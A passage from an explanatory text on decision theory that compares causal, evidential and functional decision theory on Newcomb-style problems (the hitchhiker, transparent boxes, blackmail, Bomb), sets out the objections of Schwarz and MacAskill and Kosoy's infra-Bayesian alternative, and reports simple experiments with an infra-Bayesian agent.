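Both drivers have the same record with their passengers, although one of them leaves behind 401 people who would have paid. A driver could measure his skill by sometimes ignoring his forecast and giving a lift to people chosen at random, but that still wouldn't test his forecast about anyone he left behind.

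The forecast has a clearer meaning when the hitchhiker is a computer program. The predictor can give a copy of the program the input "you are in the city" and read the output, even if the original never receives that input. The forecast is about the program's policy, which the code specifies. Nobody has written down a person's policy, so a forecast about a human hitchhiker depends on a claim about how her character and reasoning would have worked in the city.

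Predicting policies also removes a difficulty with transparent boxes. In Gary Drescher's version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that box full.

| Act on seeing the box full | Act on seeing it empty | Does the predictor fill it? | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | Yes | $1,000,000 |
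| Both | Both | No | $1,000 |
| Both | One box | No | $0 |

When the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, there is always exactly one correct forecast, because what the agent would do on seeing a full box doesn't depend on whether the box is full. When the forecast concerned the agent's actual choice, some policies made two forecasts correct and others made none.

### Functional decision theory

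Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $1,000, since she is already safe. A driver who can foresee this will leave followers of either theory in the desert. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a theory on which the hitchhiker should pay. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented that theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

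Under functional decision theory (FDT), a decision is the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor must work out what the agent's procedure would produce. Under FDT, the agent should therefore choose the best output for the procedure, considering everything that depends on that output, including the forecast.

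In simplified notation, let x be what the agent observes, F(x) the output of its decision procedure given x, and V the value of the outcome. The two theories choose the act a that maximises:

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

The symbol "do" means setting something to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it. In the CDT formula, x is evidence, so an agent who sees a full box treats the box as full whatever the agent does. In the FDT formula, x only picks out which output the agent is choosing, so the agent still gives weight to the possibility that it would have seen something else.

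With a 99 per cent accurate predictor and transparent boxes, the two possible responses to a full box have these values, if the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even though the agent can see the $1,000,000. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the hitchhiker's figures with a 99 per cent accurate driver are:

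Pay: −(0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) = −10,990

Refuse: −(0.99 × 1,000,000) = −990,000

In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth $45 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so FDT recommends paying there too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, because seeing the money would lead them to take both boxes. If it is rational to make such a commitment, they argue, it is rational to act as though one had made it. As with Mary in the assurance game, this last step is disputable, because a reason to bind oneself beforehand may not be a reason to act as if bound.

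FDT also lacks a general account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. It needs one because, if the procedure in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output, and they say that finding a way to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

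### Blackmail by a predictor

Suppose a blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

According to both CDT and EDT, a victim who has received the demand does better by paying. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who foresees refusal won't start the program. If the blackmailer's predictions are never wrong, nobody who would refuse ever receives the demand.

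Now suppose that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000e on average, while people who would pay always receive the demand and lose $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing when e is below 0.001 and paying when it is above. At e = 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends it even to a victim whose letter proves that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

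FDT and EDT disagree about how to respond to a different letter. You have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest and perfect predictor writes to you that exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and you will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and you won't pay. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But neither paying nor having a policy of paying affects whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is t, the policy costs you an extra $1,000(1 − t) on average. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

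### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds FDT's advice about blackmail insane. He imagines an extremely reliable blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. The victim will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

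If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only if the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than once in a million times. One reader objected that FDT recommends paying when the blackmailer errs more often. Schwarz accepts this, but his objection to FDT needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough.

The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have received the demand, payers lose $1 and refusers are ruined. Among everyone the blackmailer considers, refusers lose less on average. Schwarz accepts the second comparison, but thinks a better test is how well a theory handles a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits he can't prove this.

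Schwarz points out that an agent could get the same protection without FDT. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission would refuse to pay under CDT, and a blackmailer aware of this would leave them alone. This helps someone designing an agent, but it works by changing what the agent wants, so it doesn't help a victim who cares only about money decide what to do.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A reader replied that the father's situation couldn't have been the same, since the father's own existence wasn't at stake in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to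 believe that their situations were the same.

### What counts as running the same procedure

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that most predictors run anything like the agent's procedure. A predictor might just know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would then seem to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, although the evidence for one-boxing could be as strong as if the predictor had run the agent's procedure. Abram Demski replied that two-boxing may be right when the predictor uses such a weak method.

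MacAskill also questions whether there is always a fact about which procedure something is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and leaves it out wherever ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes different answers from ours, but if it means "positive", the calculator computes the same answers in another notation. The same physical machine fits both descriptions, and FDT's advice could depend on which one we choose. Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on what a physical system is computing.

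Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to make claims about which theory does better more precise. He asks which theory a policymaker should spread through a population, for example by education. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. If people's beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the population following CDT does better when

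Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

A predictor that relied on nationality would have Δ = 0, however good its past record, because teaching Scots a new decision theory wouldn't change their nationality. CDT would therefore be the better theory to teach. Likewise, a reputation for refusing blackmail helps only if it changes the blackmailer's forecast. But the best theory for a policymaker to teach may not be the one that identifies the right act for someone who has already received the blackmail letter.

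### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and taking it means burning to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right. Otherwise, it put nothing there. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else.

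FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should obey, which is that when you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the act with the best result. Here you know that taking Right costs $100 and taking Left kills you.

FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it took Left, so a bomb now shows that the predictor made a mistake. Taking Right on seeing a bomb then does no harm in the other cases, so FDT recommends it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) rules this out by stating that Omega predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb, and that its error rate applies to that situation.

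If you value your life at $10 million and the predictor has error rate e, a policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb costs $10,000,000e on average. A policy of taking Right costs $100(1 − e) on average, because when the predictor is right, it puts the bomb in Left and you pay $100 to take Right.

| Error rate | Average cost of the Left policy | Average cost of the Right policy | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
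| 0 | $0 | $100 | Left |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | Far less than a cent | $100 | Left |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $100 | Left |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | Just under $100 | Almost equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $99.90 | Right |

With the stated error rate, you would have to value your life at about $100 trillion trillion before FDT recommended Right.

### Whether a perfect predictor answers the objection

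If the predictor never errs, nobody who would take Left ever sees a bomb there. A reader of Schwarz's post generalized this reply, saying that FDT seems to do worse only in situations its followers can't reach, apart from cases where somebody punishes them for following FDT. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with some way of putting agents into it. With a perfect predictor, there is no way to put someone who takes Left in front of the bomb.

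This answers the objection only if the error rate is exactly zero. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his cases were fallible, so the cases were not impossible. The predictor in Bomb is fallible too. If a trillion trillion people with the Left policy faced it, we would expect about one of them to see a bomb in Left, take Left anyway and burn. FDT's advice is the same as at zero error, but its defenders need a different argument because they can no longer claim that the death never happens.

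Demski has another defence for the fallible case. He judges a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. On that view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepts an excellent bet and then complains about losing. But the comparison overlooks that the person looking at the bomb can still take Right and live, whereas the gambler's bet is over.

MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities means ignoring evidence. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, even by the earlier probabilities, is to choose whichever you turn out to like. That reply works for sandwiches because nobody reacts to what you would have done with a different preference. In Bomb, the predictor reacts to your policy, so the policy that is best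 on average gives a terrible result in one rare situation.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defense of FDT on the claim that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. For a fallible predictor, this supports the averages in the table, but it doesn't help the person who takes Left and finds that the predictor was wrong this time.

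In practice, doubt about whether the predictor is genuine matters more than the stated error rate. Suppose you think the predictor might be a fraud that puts bombs in Left at random half the time. If you put the chance of this above about 1 in 50,000, the Left policy costs more than $100 on average, and FDT itself recommends Right. Few people could put the chance lower than that for a dead stranger. The objection remains in principle, since MacAskill may stipulate that you have no such doubt.

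### Replacing Omega with an adversary

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to handle Omega without working out what a false mathematical statement would imply. Her proposal is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may leave parts of the world unspecified. The agent assumes the worst about those parts and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Kosoy replaces Omega's forecast with a guess by an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law. The agent can't see the guess, but it receives an enormous reward if its behaviour later shows the guess was wrong. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so it avoids guesses that would earn the agent this reward.

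In counterfactual mugging, Murphy guesses whether the agent would pay after tails. Kosoy's own example, scaled to a prize of $100 and a payment of $10, gives an extra $200 for a wrong guess that comes to light. The average results per round are:

| Agent's policy after tails | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | $95 | $45 |
| Refuse | $150 | $0 | $0 |

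The agent pays, as FDT recommends. In the worst case for each policy, Murphy's guess is correct, so the agent behaves as though its policy controlled the guess. The agent never collects the $200 if the real Omega is always right.

One objection is that adding a reward changes the problem, because Newcomb's problem already states what the agent receives when the predictor errs. Kosoy answers that the agent should be judged by what it earns. Over many rounds with an accurate predictor, it learns to earn as much as an FDT agent would, even though it believes something strange about a case that never happens.

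The method works only if a harmful wrong guess can be discovered, although Kosoy presented it as a solution to every problem involving Omega. The results below for the earlier cases assume a perfect predictor and a large enough reward.

| Case | Wrong guess that would hurt the agent | Can the agent expose it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "The victim will pay" | Yes, by refusing | The victim refuses |
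| Bomb | "The agent will take Right" | Yes, by taking Left | The agent takes Left |
| Hitchhiker | "She will refuse" | No, she stays in the desert | She has no reason to pay |
| Drescher's transparent boxes | "The agent will take both" | No, the box is empty | The agent has no reason to one-box |

The hitchhiker dies whatever her policy is if Murphy guesses that she will refuse to pay, and nothing shows that the guess was wrong. So paying and refusing have the same worst case, a loss of $1,000,000.

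Making the driver slightly unreliable removes the problem. Kosoy represents an imperfect predictor as a perfect one whose forecast is sometimes scrambled before anyone acts on it. If this happens 1 per cent of the time, a hitchhiker whom Murphy has wrongly labelled a refuser occasionally reaches the city, pays and exposes the mistake. With a reward of at least $98 million, her worst case is a loss of $10,990 if she pays and $990,000 if she refuses, the same figures as under FDT. The required reward grows as the driver's error rate falls, and at zero error no reward is large enough.

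The method also needs changing for an agent that can toss a coin Omega can't foresee. Omega can then forecast only probabilities, and no single act proves a probability wrong. Kosoy suggests testing the forecasts with an imaginary gambler. If Omega gives one-boxing probability p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent one-boxes and loses $1 when it two-boxes. With accurate forecasts, the average gain is

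p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0

If the agent always one-boxes while Omega keeps forecasting 50 per cent, the gambler wins $1 every round. A predictor is therefore bad if the gambler's winnings grow without limit, though no single round is enough to show this.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported tests of a working infra-Bayesian program. Their version of Newcomb's problem put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing and made a forecast with accuracy R. With prizes in this ratio, one-boxing is better when R is above 0.55, as Neal calculated. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at R = 0.55 and earned the highest possible average.

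The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this result doesn't show that an agent could discover a predictor on its own or that Murphy's guesses work in practice.

In other experiments, Aryal and colleagues tested the effect of planning for the worst case by comparing the agent with an ordinary Bayesian learner, which averages over the possibilities. Each agent chose repeatedly between two levers, one paying $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of costing $1,000. The table shows each agent's median loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

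| Worlds that were risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right expectation | Bayesian agent that expected 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | $9.60 | $9.60 | $609.60 |
| 1 per cent | $39.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Caution protected the agent when risk was common, and the agent didn't need to be told how common it was. When risk was rare, the agent avoided a lever that was usually safe and lost about 100 times as much as the Bayesian learner.

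None of these experiments included a forecast that could prevent the situation it was about. In Newcomb's problem, the player always makes a choice, and that choice shows whether the predictor was right. The program handles only problems in which each round is independent of the others, so Aryal and colleagues would have to extend it to model the hitchhiker problem, which begins in the desert and continues in the city.
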